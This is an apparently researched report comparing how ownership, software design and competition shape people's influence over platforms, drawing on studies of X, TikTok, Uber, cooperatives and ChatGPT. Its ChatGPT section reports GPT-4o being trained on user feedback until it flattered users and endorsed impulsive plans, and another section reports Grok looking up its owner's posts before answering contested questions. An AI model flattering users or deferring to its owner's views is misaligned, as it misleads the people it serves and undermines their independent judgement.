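| At any size, soon after rivals cut their prices | Competition |
| Once they grow large, even without strong rivals | The difficulty of coordinating many people, which is closer to the design explanation |
| Where members direct hired workers who have no vote | Ownership, because the members now gain from controlling other people |
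| Rarely, even when they are large and have strong rivals | Ownership, because investors' controls then look like a choice |

The investigator needs to follow each cooperative separately, because an average can suggest convergence where none has occurred. Suppose 50 cooperatives use loose controls and score 40 for influence, while another 50 use tight controls and score 25. Five years later, 10 of the first group and 30 of the second are still open. The average has fallen from 32.5 to 28.75, although no cooperative changed its software. Competition may still have caused the fall by closing more of the cooperatives with loose controls.

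The cases above show little sign that controls came to resemble those of investor-owned firms. The German collective kept live tracking off, but it paid only the minimum wage, and many members did extra work without recording the hours. The pressure Luxemburg described seems to have affected their pay and free time more than their discretion. The Drivers Cooperative gave up its own platform before anyone could see whether growth would bring tighter control.

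Two cases covering only a few years can't settle the matter. Eccher (2025) studied two other platform cooperatives for sixteen months, which is also short for a process that might take a decade. CoopCycle's members would be a better test because they use the same software in different cities. If the members facing the toughest competition were the ones that turned on live tracking, that would favour the competition explanation.

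### Drivers with other work

People may also have influence, or feel that they do, because they can earn a living elsewhere. Oppegaard (2026), in *Dependence and non-intervention*, studied taxi drivers who use apps in Oslo. The apps' algorithms are opaque, unpredictable and non-negotiable, yet drivers stressed their own flexibility and didn't necessarily feel controlled.

Oppegaard gives two reasons. The first is that drivers could use several apps and also find passengers without one, so they didn't depend on any single company. The second is that the apps controlled them mostly through the market, without intervening in how they drove. Only the first concerns outside options, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

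It also describes how drivers experienced control, which isn't the same as their influence over the system. A driver in Oslo could ignore an app on a bad day but couldn't negotiate its pay formula.

Even so, outside options could explain a difference between two systems with similar owners and software, so an investigator should record them. They may have affected the German comparison. Only eight of the collective's 15 members worked for it full-time, and people with another income can more easily afford to turn down orders or vote against a profitable feature.

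Researchers could isolate this cause by comparing drivers who use the same app in the same city, some of whom might get 90% of their income from it and others 30%. If the less dependent drivers refused more trips without ending up worse off, neither the app's owner nor its software could explain the difference, though experience or savings might. Researchers could also test this when a second app arrives, since it gives every driver somewhere else to work.

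A new app may give drivers a credible threat to leave, but it may also force fares down. An investigator should therefore track fares and drivers' alternatives separately.

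## What happens when the owner changes and the technology stays

Cooperatives and investor-owned firms usually differ in size, members and software as well as ownership. Comparing one system before and after a sale can remove most of these differences, because the day after the sale closes, the same program is still running for the same users under a new owner.

Two recent sales came close to changing only the owner: Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, and the transfer of TikTok's US business to mostly American investors in January 2026. In both cases, the relevant system is the algorithm that selects and orders the posts in a user's feed. Researchers have mostly measured which political content the feed promotes, but this is only an indirect measure of human influence. A new political tilt would show that an owner can change what millions of people see, but not whether those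 people could object to the change or get it reversed.

### Setting up a before-and-after test

The investigator chooses a measure and records it several times before anyone expects a sale, because staff and users often react to a deal long before it closes. Twitter's board accepted Musk's offer in April 2022, six months before he took over, so a baseline from that autumn could already include some effects of the sale.

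Estimating the effect of a sale also requires a comparison group, such as a similar platform that kept the same owner. Suppose a feed boosts right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones, and the gap grows from 10 points before a sale to 16 after it. If the gap on the comparison platform grows from 8 to 12 over the same period, the estimated effect of the sale is 6 − 4, or 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the gaps on both platforms would have changed by the same amount without the sale, which may be wrong if an election affected one platform more than the other.

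Next, she lists what else changed. A new owner may dismiss engineers, rewrite the ranking rules and drive away some users within weeks. Changes the owner ordered are part of the total effect of ownership, as in the earlier example of cooperatives choosing their own software. But they make it impossible to tell what the new owner would have done with the old software. A change the previous managers had already scheduled isn't an effect of the new owner.

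Finally, a sale is one event, even if a researcher collects millions of posts. To judge whether a 2-point change is unusual, the researcher can look at platforms that didn't change owners. If their gaps moved by at least 2 points in 6 out of 20 years, the change after the sale isn't unusual.

### Twitter's tilt before and just after the sale

The best evidence from before the sale comes from Twitter's own experiment, which Huszár and others published in 2022. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company kept about two million randomly chosen users on a reverse-chronological feed and compared it with the algorithmic feed. The algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) adds that the tilt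 appeared in six of the seven countries studied, but that Huszár's team found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) uses data collected from 2 to 25 November 2022, after Musk took over on 28 October, so it can't serve as a second baseline. The paper describes this period, which includes the US midterm elections, as coming before the major changes to the platform. But Musk laid off about half the staff on 4 November. Even if the algorithm was still the one he had inherited, many of the people who ran it had gone.

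Duskin and colleagues used 18 automated accounts that followed different mixes of people. Twice a day they recorded the first 50 posts in each account's algorithmic and chronological feeds, and scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The algorithm moved the average score about 0.12 to the right. Following a mostly right-leaning network rather than a left-leaning one moved it by 1.54, about 13 times as much.

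These results count against the claim that Musk's ownership created the rightward tilt, since the tilt existed before he took over. They don't show whether he increased it. One study followed real users in several countries and the other followed automated accounts in one country, so an investigator can't measure the change by comparing their results.

### Musk as owner and as user

Efstratiou and colleagues analysed feeds that other researchers had collected from 806 Americans in February 2023. To balance the sample politically, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The US president's official account came second in both, appearing in 74 people's chronological feeds and 68 people's algorithmic feeds.

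Right-leaning accounts in general also gained more from the algorithm than left-leaning ones did. That advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for whether Musk had replied to or reposted an account, whether Twitter had verified it, and how it posted. Accounts that stirred up conflict gained exposure, and right-leaning accounts stirred up conflict more often. Left-leaning accounts still lost some exposure after these controls.

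Ownership may still have made a difference. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice as many as expected if his interactions had been evenly spread, and his attention was the strongest predictor of gains. That attention may be one way an owner affects the feed, so controlling for it can hide part of ownership's effect. The reward for stirring up conflict is easier to attribute to design, because any platform that ranks posts by expected reactions may create the same incentive.

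But Musk was also one of the most followed people on Twitter before he bought it, and anyone with that many followers can raise the visibility of an account by replying to it. The study doesn't measure how much his attention raised an account's visibility before 28 October 2022, when he was already famous but didn't own the company, so it can't separate the effect of his ownership from the effect of his fame.

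There is some evidence that Musk used his position as owner to promote his own posts. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers had artificially boosted them after one about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed feeds from 11 to 27 February, so this boost may account for part of what they found. If the report is right, the boost explains the prominence of Musk's own account better than it explains the older tilt towards the right.

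Data from later years are harder to use because Twitter, which Musk renamed X, kept changing its design. According to the code it published in March 2023, X ranked each post by a weighted sum of the reactions it expected, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note that X published a new prediction model in January 2026 and that the weights it released in August cut the weight of a reply to 5.

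Changing that one number can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the first has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while the second has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. Under the old weights, the first scores 0.32 and the second about 0.27. With the new reply weight, and if a like still counts 0.5, the first scores 0.15 and the second 0.225. A researcher who compared 2022 with 2026 would therefore be comparing at least two algorithms as well as two owners.

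### What switching X's algorithm on and off did

The strongest evidence that X's feed changes political opinions comes from a randomised experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), published in Nature as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. At the start, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

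Random assignment created two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could compare those who stayed with those who switched the algorithm on. Among people who had been using the algorithm, they could compare those who stayed with those who switched it off. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to people who stayed on their original feed:

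| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, crime and inflation | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

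All four changes from switching on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching off were. The switching-off experiment had 3,759 people and the other only 1,206, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the second result. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other side, though outside researchers have since affected that hostility by re-ranking X's feed.

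Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and among political posts it favoured conservative ones. People who switched it on began following conservative activists. Those who later switch it off keep following the accounts they found through it, so their chronological feed still contains much of what the algorithm promoted.

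However, participants who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the survey didn't capture, such as a stronger wish for control. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. Most of the evidence that people stayed on their assigned feed is self-reported, with 85% saying they did so most or all of the time.

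None of this identifies the effect of Musk's ownership, because everyone in the experiment used a platform he owned and the researchers varied only the feed. To measure that effect, they would have needed to run the same experiment before the sale and compare the results. Gauthier and colleagues cite the Huszár study as evidence that the algorithm already gave priority to right-wing content under previous owners. They also say their results depend on the owner's preferences, which is plausible, but their experiment can't show how much.

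An investigator who measured human influence by counting the settings users control would give X credit for letting them turn the algorithm off whenever they liked. Yet after seven weeks without the algorithm, people's opinions were no different from those of people who had kept it. A legal right to a different feed could also leave opinions unchanged.

### Comparing X with Facebook and Instagram

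During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. Guess and others (2023) found that the switch had no detectable effect on those users' political attitudes or polarisation, although it changed the political content they saw and made them less active.

It is tempting to set this result beside the conservative shift on X and conclude that Musk's feed persuades people while Mark Zuckerberg's doesn't. But Guess and others tested only what happens when people switch an algorithm off. The matching result from X is also null:

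| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Not tested | No detectable political effect |
| X, 2023 | More conservative opinions | No detectable political effect |

Two platforms with different owners had the same result in the only like-for-like comparison. The design explanation predicts this, but the match is weak evidence because lasting effects from earlier use could hide a difference between the owners in both experiments.

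The untested case, Facebook users who switch on the algorithmic feed for the first time, would be more informative. If their opinions also changed, Musk's ownership would not be necessary for this kind of effect. If they didn't, the cause could be the owner, the users, the year or the greater amount of politics on X. Duskin and colleagues also cite later work suggesting that a temporary measure by Meta may have reduced the untrustworthy sources in Facebook's algorithmic feed during the experiment, which complicates the comparison.

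### TikTok's new owners

After a US law required TikTok to distance itself from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, a new joint venture took over the app's American business on 22 January 2026. According to NewsOne's *Understanding TikTok's New Ownership* (2026), the venture's investors include the cloud computing company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, and users stayed on the same app, as Techdirt points out.

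ByteDance kept the algorithm, so TikTok's US business and its algorithm now have different owners. The joint venture licenses the algorithm and decides which content to remove. In *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote the venture's promise to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on data from US users. They want the venture to publish the licence, because its terms might prevent the new owners from changing parts of the software.

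Within days of the U.S. takeover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. Many blamed Larry Ellison of Oracle, an ally of President Trump. Eight academics tested the suppression claim in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026). They counted public posts containing keywords such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein" between 1 and 29 January, and compared them with posts about recipes and the Oscars.

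TikTok posts on every topic fell almost to zero on 25 January and began to recover about a day later, and views followed the same pattern. Suppression of political content should not have affected recipe posts, so the researchers thought a server outage was the more likely cause. TikTok had reported an outage, and a winter storm was cutting off power in parts of the eastern United States that weekend. The researchers found no evidence of systematic suppression.

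The recipe videos were a good comparison group, but the outage still makes the result hard to interpret. It came three days after the transfer, and the data end four days after it. That leaves only a few ordinary days to look for the new owners' influence. The totals could also miss the removal of a few posts, or a fall in anti-Trump videos offset by a rise in pro-Trump ones. The academics could not see individual users' feeds or private messages, where some users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein".

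There may also have been little to find yet. In WBHM's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, a TikTok spokeswoman said that the algorithm hadn't changed since the new investors arrived. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, replied that researchers can't verify such statements. If the spokeswoman was right, the feed would have looked much the same whether or not the investors planned to alter it later, so a null result from the first week is very weak evidence of their intentions.

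### Why retraining spoils the test

TikTok came closest to having a new owner with the old technology between the transfer and the retraining. After the retraining, both are new, and the feed could change because the investors want different content or because training on American users' data changes what the model recommends, even without any political instruction.

TikTok could separate these causes by keeping a copy of the old algorithm and showing several versions to randomly chosen users. The figures here are invented:

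| Version | Share of recommended political videos that lean Republican |
|---|---|
| Old algorithm, old moderation rules | 50% |
| Old algorithm, new moderation rules | 51% |
| Algorithm retrained on US data, new moderation rules | 55% |
| Retrained algorithm with the owners' further adjustments | 56% |

In this example, 4 points of the 6-point increase come from retraining on US data. Researchers running a before-and-after study might attribute all 6 to the owners' politics. The 4 points are still a consequence of the deal, which included the retraining, but they don't show what the owners wanted.

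Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they could compare the American app with TikTok in Canada or Britain, where ByteDance is still in charge. That would help rule out worldwide events and ordinary app updates, but not retraining, because the new owners and the new training both arrived only in the United States.

A company's written rules are easier to compare, because retraining doesn't affect them. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) scores TikTok's 2026 privacy policy lower than its 2024 version for transparency and user protection, mainly because the earlier policy allowed other companies in the corporate group remote access to user data only "as needed" and the new one drops that limit. To attribute this change to the new owners, an investigator would still have to check when TikTok decided on it and whether its rivals loosened their policies over the same two years.

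### Later audits of TikTok

Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 political accounts from 3 to 28 April 2026 and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour. When they treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, one side appeared to get more views per follower than the other, with apparent odds of less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ of this happening by chance. But a video's view count is nearly the same from one hour to the next, so the readings were not independent, and the difference disappeared when they compared accounts instead.

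To check the first method, the researchers assigned political positions to the accounts at random, so any difference between the sides would be meaningless. The method still produced a statistically significant difference 95% of the time, while comparing accounts produced one about 4% of the time. Much of the public evidence for political suppression on TikTok pools posts or hashtags in a similar way.

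Ibrahim and Girmay could detect only moderate or large effects, because just 31 accounts posted about Trump in the period. Their data are compatible with a randomly chosen pro-Trump account having greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account almost 75% of the time. They also didn't measure the same accounts before the sale, so equal treatment in April can't show whether the new owners had changed anything.

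*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible baseline. It reports 323 experiments with automated accounts, run while ByteDance still controlled the app. An earlier version has the result as its title, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). As with Twitter, a tilt towards Republicans today wouldn't by itself be evidence that owners friendly to Trump had introduced it.

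The two audits can't be combined into a before-and-after test, because one measured what TikTok recommended to new accounts and the other measured how many views existing accounts received. Repeating the 2024 experiments would give a proper comparison, although it would need to account for the absence of a presidential race. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

### When a chatbot looks up its owner's opinions

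An owner's views sometimes show up in a product so plainly that no baseline seems necessary. In July 2025, shortly after Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, users and journalists reported that the chatbot sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They could see the searches in the reasoning summary that Grok displayed.

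The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found nothing in Grok's standing instructions that told it to consult Musk. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI later gave a similar explanation, saying that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions.

The searches are strong evidence that Musk's opinions could reach users through Grok, but much weaker evidence that he arranged it. Suppose an investigator thinks such searches had a 40% chance of occurring if xAI had deliberately tied Grok to Musk's views, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of a deliberate choice. She then learns that the instructions didn't mention Musk. If she gives this a 30% chance under a deliberate choice, since xAI could have used training instead,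 and a 90% chance under an accident, the ratio is 1/3. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.3, so the findings together barely change her initial estimate.

Even if it was an accident, neither design nor ownership fully explains the case. The flaw was in the design, and the same software might have followed the views of any owner who posted enough of them online. But the answers would have depended on who that owner was, so a sale of xAI could have changed Grok's answers about Israel without any change to the code.

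Evidence of intent would be stronger if records showed that the owner complained about a particular answer, staff then gave Grok new instructions, and its answers changed on that subject but not on others. To learn how this affected users' influence, an investigator would also have to test whether they noticed. A user who doesn't see that a chatbot looked up its owner's opinion has no reason to discount the answer.

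## What happens when the design changes and the owner stays

A software change under the same owners is the reverse of a sale. Companies update their software constantly, so an investigator has far more of these changes to choose from than sales.

The investigator should ask whether the new design changes how much influence people have and, if it gives them more, whether the owner keeps it once it costs money. As with a legal mandate, a change in influence is only weak evidence about the cause. The owner's treatment of a costly improvement is more informative:

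| What the owner does with a design that gives people more influence | What this favours |
|---|---|
| Keeps it when it costs nothing | Neither explanation |
| Keeps it for years although it lowers profits | Design, unless a law or the threat of lawsuits forces the owner to keep it |
| Drops it although profits are comfortable | Ownership |
| Drops it after losing customers to rivals | Competition |

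Owners mostly release changes they expect to gain from, so improvements that would hurt the owner are rare among published updates. Researchers have partly overcome this problem by changing a company's product without its permission.

### Uber's switch to dynamic pricing

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when Uber stopped taking a fixed share of each fare in the UK. Fares used to depend on a trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept 20%, later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and factors Uber hasn't disclosed.

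The researchers worked without Uber's permission. Data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers had used this right through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The drivers' files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They also included what passengers had paid, which Uber had removed from drivers' weekly statements.

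| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour on the app, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour spent driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean cut | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel, compare the year before the change with the year after. Among 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

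Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. Pay fell by 14% per hour on the app but by only 3% per hour of driving. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their time on the app driving in the year before the change, and 53% in the year after. The pricing algorithm may not have caused the extra waiting, because managers decide on recruitment, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many newcomers. Having more drivers on the road costs Uber very little, since it doesn't pay them to wait.

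The amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, but that figure probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was still 20% in 2020. The amounts also don't appear to be adjusted for inflation, which was high between the two periods.

To measure predictability, Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted drivers' pay in another. The models used more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance and time of day. They were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. The following year's score rose to 0.89, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns in time. The −54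 may also overstate how much pay patterns changed, because a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023.

### One fare under both systems

Suppose a passenger pays £30. Under Uber's earlier fixed 25% commission, the driver would have received £22.50 and Uber £7.50. With dynamic pricing, Uber might pay the driver £16.50 and keep £13.50, or 45%. Before accepting the trip, the driver sees what she will earn but not what the passenger will pay, and Uber forbids her to ask the passenger.

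Uber's average percentage cut per fare can stay the same while its share of the total money grows. For example, Uber might keep 50p of a £10 fare (5%) and £13.50 of a £30 fare (45%). The average cut would still be 25%, the same as the old commission, but Uber would keep £14 of the £40 the two passengers paid instead of £10. These amounts are invented, but Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger percentage of more expensive fares.

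Uber's new pricing rule directly changed how fares are split while the company and its owners stayed the same, so design clearly affects what drivers get. It also affects their influence, although they had no say over the formula in either period. Drivers used to know Uber's percentage, and a higher fare automatically raised their pay. When the rule changed, they lost the information they would need to dispute a payment and some of their knowledge of which trips were worth taking. Uber has since restored a little of this information by showing drivers its average cut for the week.

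The change also favoured the owner. A drivers' cooperative could use an equally complex algorithm to set fares and still pay members a fixed share. But almost any company will keep a change that raises its income, so Uber's decision to keep dynamic pricing does little to separate the effect of ownership from that of competition.

### Uber's response and the limits of the audit

Uber told the BBC in *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* that some claims in the report were "totally false" and that its average weekly cut had been stable for several years. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. Neither reply contradicts the study's main findings, because the study also found a stable mean cut, and total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers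 are working.

The sample is a better reason for caution. The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and people who ask a campaigning organisation for help with their data may be unhappier with Uber than most drivers. Worker Info Exchange, which commissioned the study according to the BBC, also wants a ban on dynamic pay.

Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing too. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London a few months before some other cities, so researchers might be able to isolate its effect by comparing drivers in London with drivers in those cities. However, Uber hasn't published the dates, and most of the drivers in this sample worked in London.

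### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

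This resembles the approval loop that Mitchell and colleagues warned about, and it fits the favourable ratings that users gave to disempowering conversations with Claude. OpenAI describes the flattery as a design mistake. The company owned ChatGPT before and after the update, and the model's behaviour changed because its training changed.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add a commercial motive. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Four said that users in the trial were more likely to return to the chosen version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered people and prolonged conversations too readily, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures. Its managers wanted people to come back, though they may not have wanted the flattery.

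OpenAI gave up those extra visits when it withdrew the update, so it did reverse a design that was succeeding by one of its own measures. But users were already mocking the update in public, and keeping it might have hurt OpenAI more. The company also went back only as far as a version from late March, because an earlier one would have lacked improvements in maths, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have considered the March version too flattering as well.

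### Why GPT-4o came back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was less flattering and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Thousands of people protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, though only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

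In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o during the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many protesters also objected to losing their choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that losing this choice helped turn private disappointment into a collective demand for rights, though she found only an association. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how many ChatGPT users agreed.

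OpenAI (2026) says it restored the model after feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who preferred the model's warmth and wanted more time to move their work to another one. This doesn't explain why the company agreed, because subscribers provide income, and OpenAI had a reason to listen even if it cared only about revenue.

OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, which fits a concern for revenue slightly better than a wish to satisfy everyone who had asked for it. But running an old model for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, so a non-profit might also have limited access. Records of cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence. If OpenAI's managers reversed course after seeing a wave of cancellations, revenue probably mattered, but if they did so before anyone had counted the cancellations, the protest alone may have persuaded them.

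OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although it remained available to software developers, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more control over tone. If that percentage is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates demand among those who could select GPT-4o. For example, if only subscribers could select it and they made up 5% of users, 2% of subscribers still chose it each day.

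The protesters had influence, since they got a product decision reversed within days, but they couldn't make the reversal permanent. The model they won back was also more likely to tell them what they wanted to hear. From the same event, an investigator might therefore record more influence over the company's decisions and less independence in users' judgement.

### Re-ranking X without the company

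*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed what people saw on X in July and August 2024 without the company's involvement. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The server then reordered the feed before the participant saw it, which added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

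The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. Nothing changed for the first three days. One group of 727 people was then divided at random between a normal feed and one that pushed down posts showing at least four of the eight kinds of content. The other 529 people got either a normal feed or one with more of those posts. Everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

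| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile or antidemocratic posts | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile or antidemocratic posts | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted. Unlike many users, all the participants used X on a computer and saw at least some political content.

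The experiment supports the design explanation because X had the same owner in every group, and changing the order of posts was still enough to change how people felt. Elon Musk didn't have to agree to the change. But warmer feelings didn't give participants more influence. They had no more say over the researchers' ranking than over X's, and about 74% noticed no effect on their experience. Participants would have gained influence if the extension had let them choose the ranking themselves.

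The experiment also bears on whether a company would lose money by making such a change. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and they expect any real effect to be small. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, the rate of likes was about a sixth lower and the rate of reposts more than a third lower, which a company that sells advertising would notice.

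*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) describes a larger experiment that may help to settle the matter. It tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit through an extension, which 9,386 people kept for at least a week. According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation fell "without sacrificing engagement". The three platforms have different owners, so if one of the algorithms had the same effect on all three, that would favour the design explanation, provided the researchers allowed for differences between the platforms' users.

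### A simulated network with no owner

Researchers can remove the owner by simulating a social network. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 artificial users with ages, incomes, party loyalties and interests drawn from an American election survey. A language model decided what each user posted and reposted, and whom they followed, over 10,000 steps.

Three familiar faults appeared:

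- **Partisan separation:** Simulated users mostly followed members of their own party. On a scale from −1 (only their own side) to 1 (only others), the network averaged −0.84.
- **Unequal attention:** The top 10% of users had about 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.
- **More reach for extreme users:** Strong partisans had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

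Larooij and Törnberg attribute these faults to a feedback loop. Users repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and provocative accounts gain followers and become even more visible.

Half of each simulated feed consisted of popular posts by strangers, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement, so their claim that the faults arose without a recommendation algorithm isn't quite right. The chronological version came closer to having no algorithm, because it sorted strangers' posts by time. Attention became much more equal in that version, but partisan separation remained and extreme users gained an even larger advantage.

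Larooij and Törnberg tested five other changes, and none removed all three faults. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced extreme users' advantage and slightly reduced partisan separation, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. The experiment on X measured people's feelings rather than who followed whom, so the two results don't contradict each other.

These faults appeared even though nobody in the simulation sold advertising or had political aims, so they don't require a profit-seeking owner, at least among simulated users. That supports the broad design explanation, that the basic features of following and reposting cause the faults, and counts against the narrower view that a better ranking algorithm would be enough to fix them.

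The support is limited because the simulated users may not behave like people. Language models are trained on text that includes a lot of partisan argument, so they may reproduce partisan behaviour whatever the network's design. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they were probably trained on much of the same text. Even if the loop works as described, the simulation can't show how much of the trouble on X or Facebook comes from the loop and how much from what their owners added. It also doesn't measure whether users could change the rules.

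### Do costly improvements last?

GPT-5 is the best example so far of an improvement that seems to have hurt its owner. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

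OpenAI kept the safer model as the default instead of bringing back GPT-4o, and in the same month it released an update meant to recognise users in distress more reliably. It also let people choose friendlier personalities and announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations. The improvement therefore lasted for at least its first few months, while the company looked for other ways to make ChatGPT more appealing.

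In the message, Turley blamed "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", which favours the competition explanation. But OpenAI also needed billions of dollars from investors and had to justify a $500 billion valuation, so its owners had their own reasons to want growth. By November it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which made it risky to abandon the safer design. OpenAI also changed its corporate structure that October, so ownership wasn't perfectly constant. Because these pressures were all present at once, we can't tell from this case which of them mattered most.

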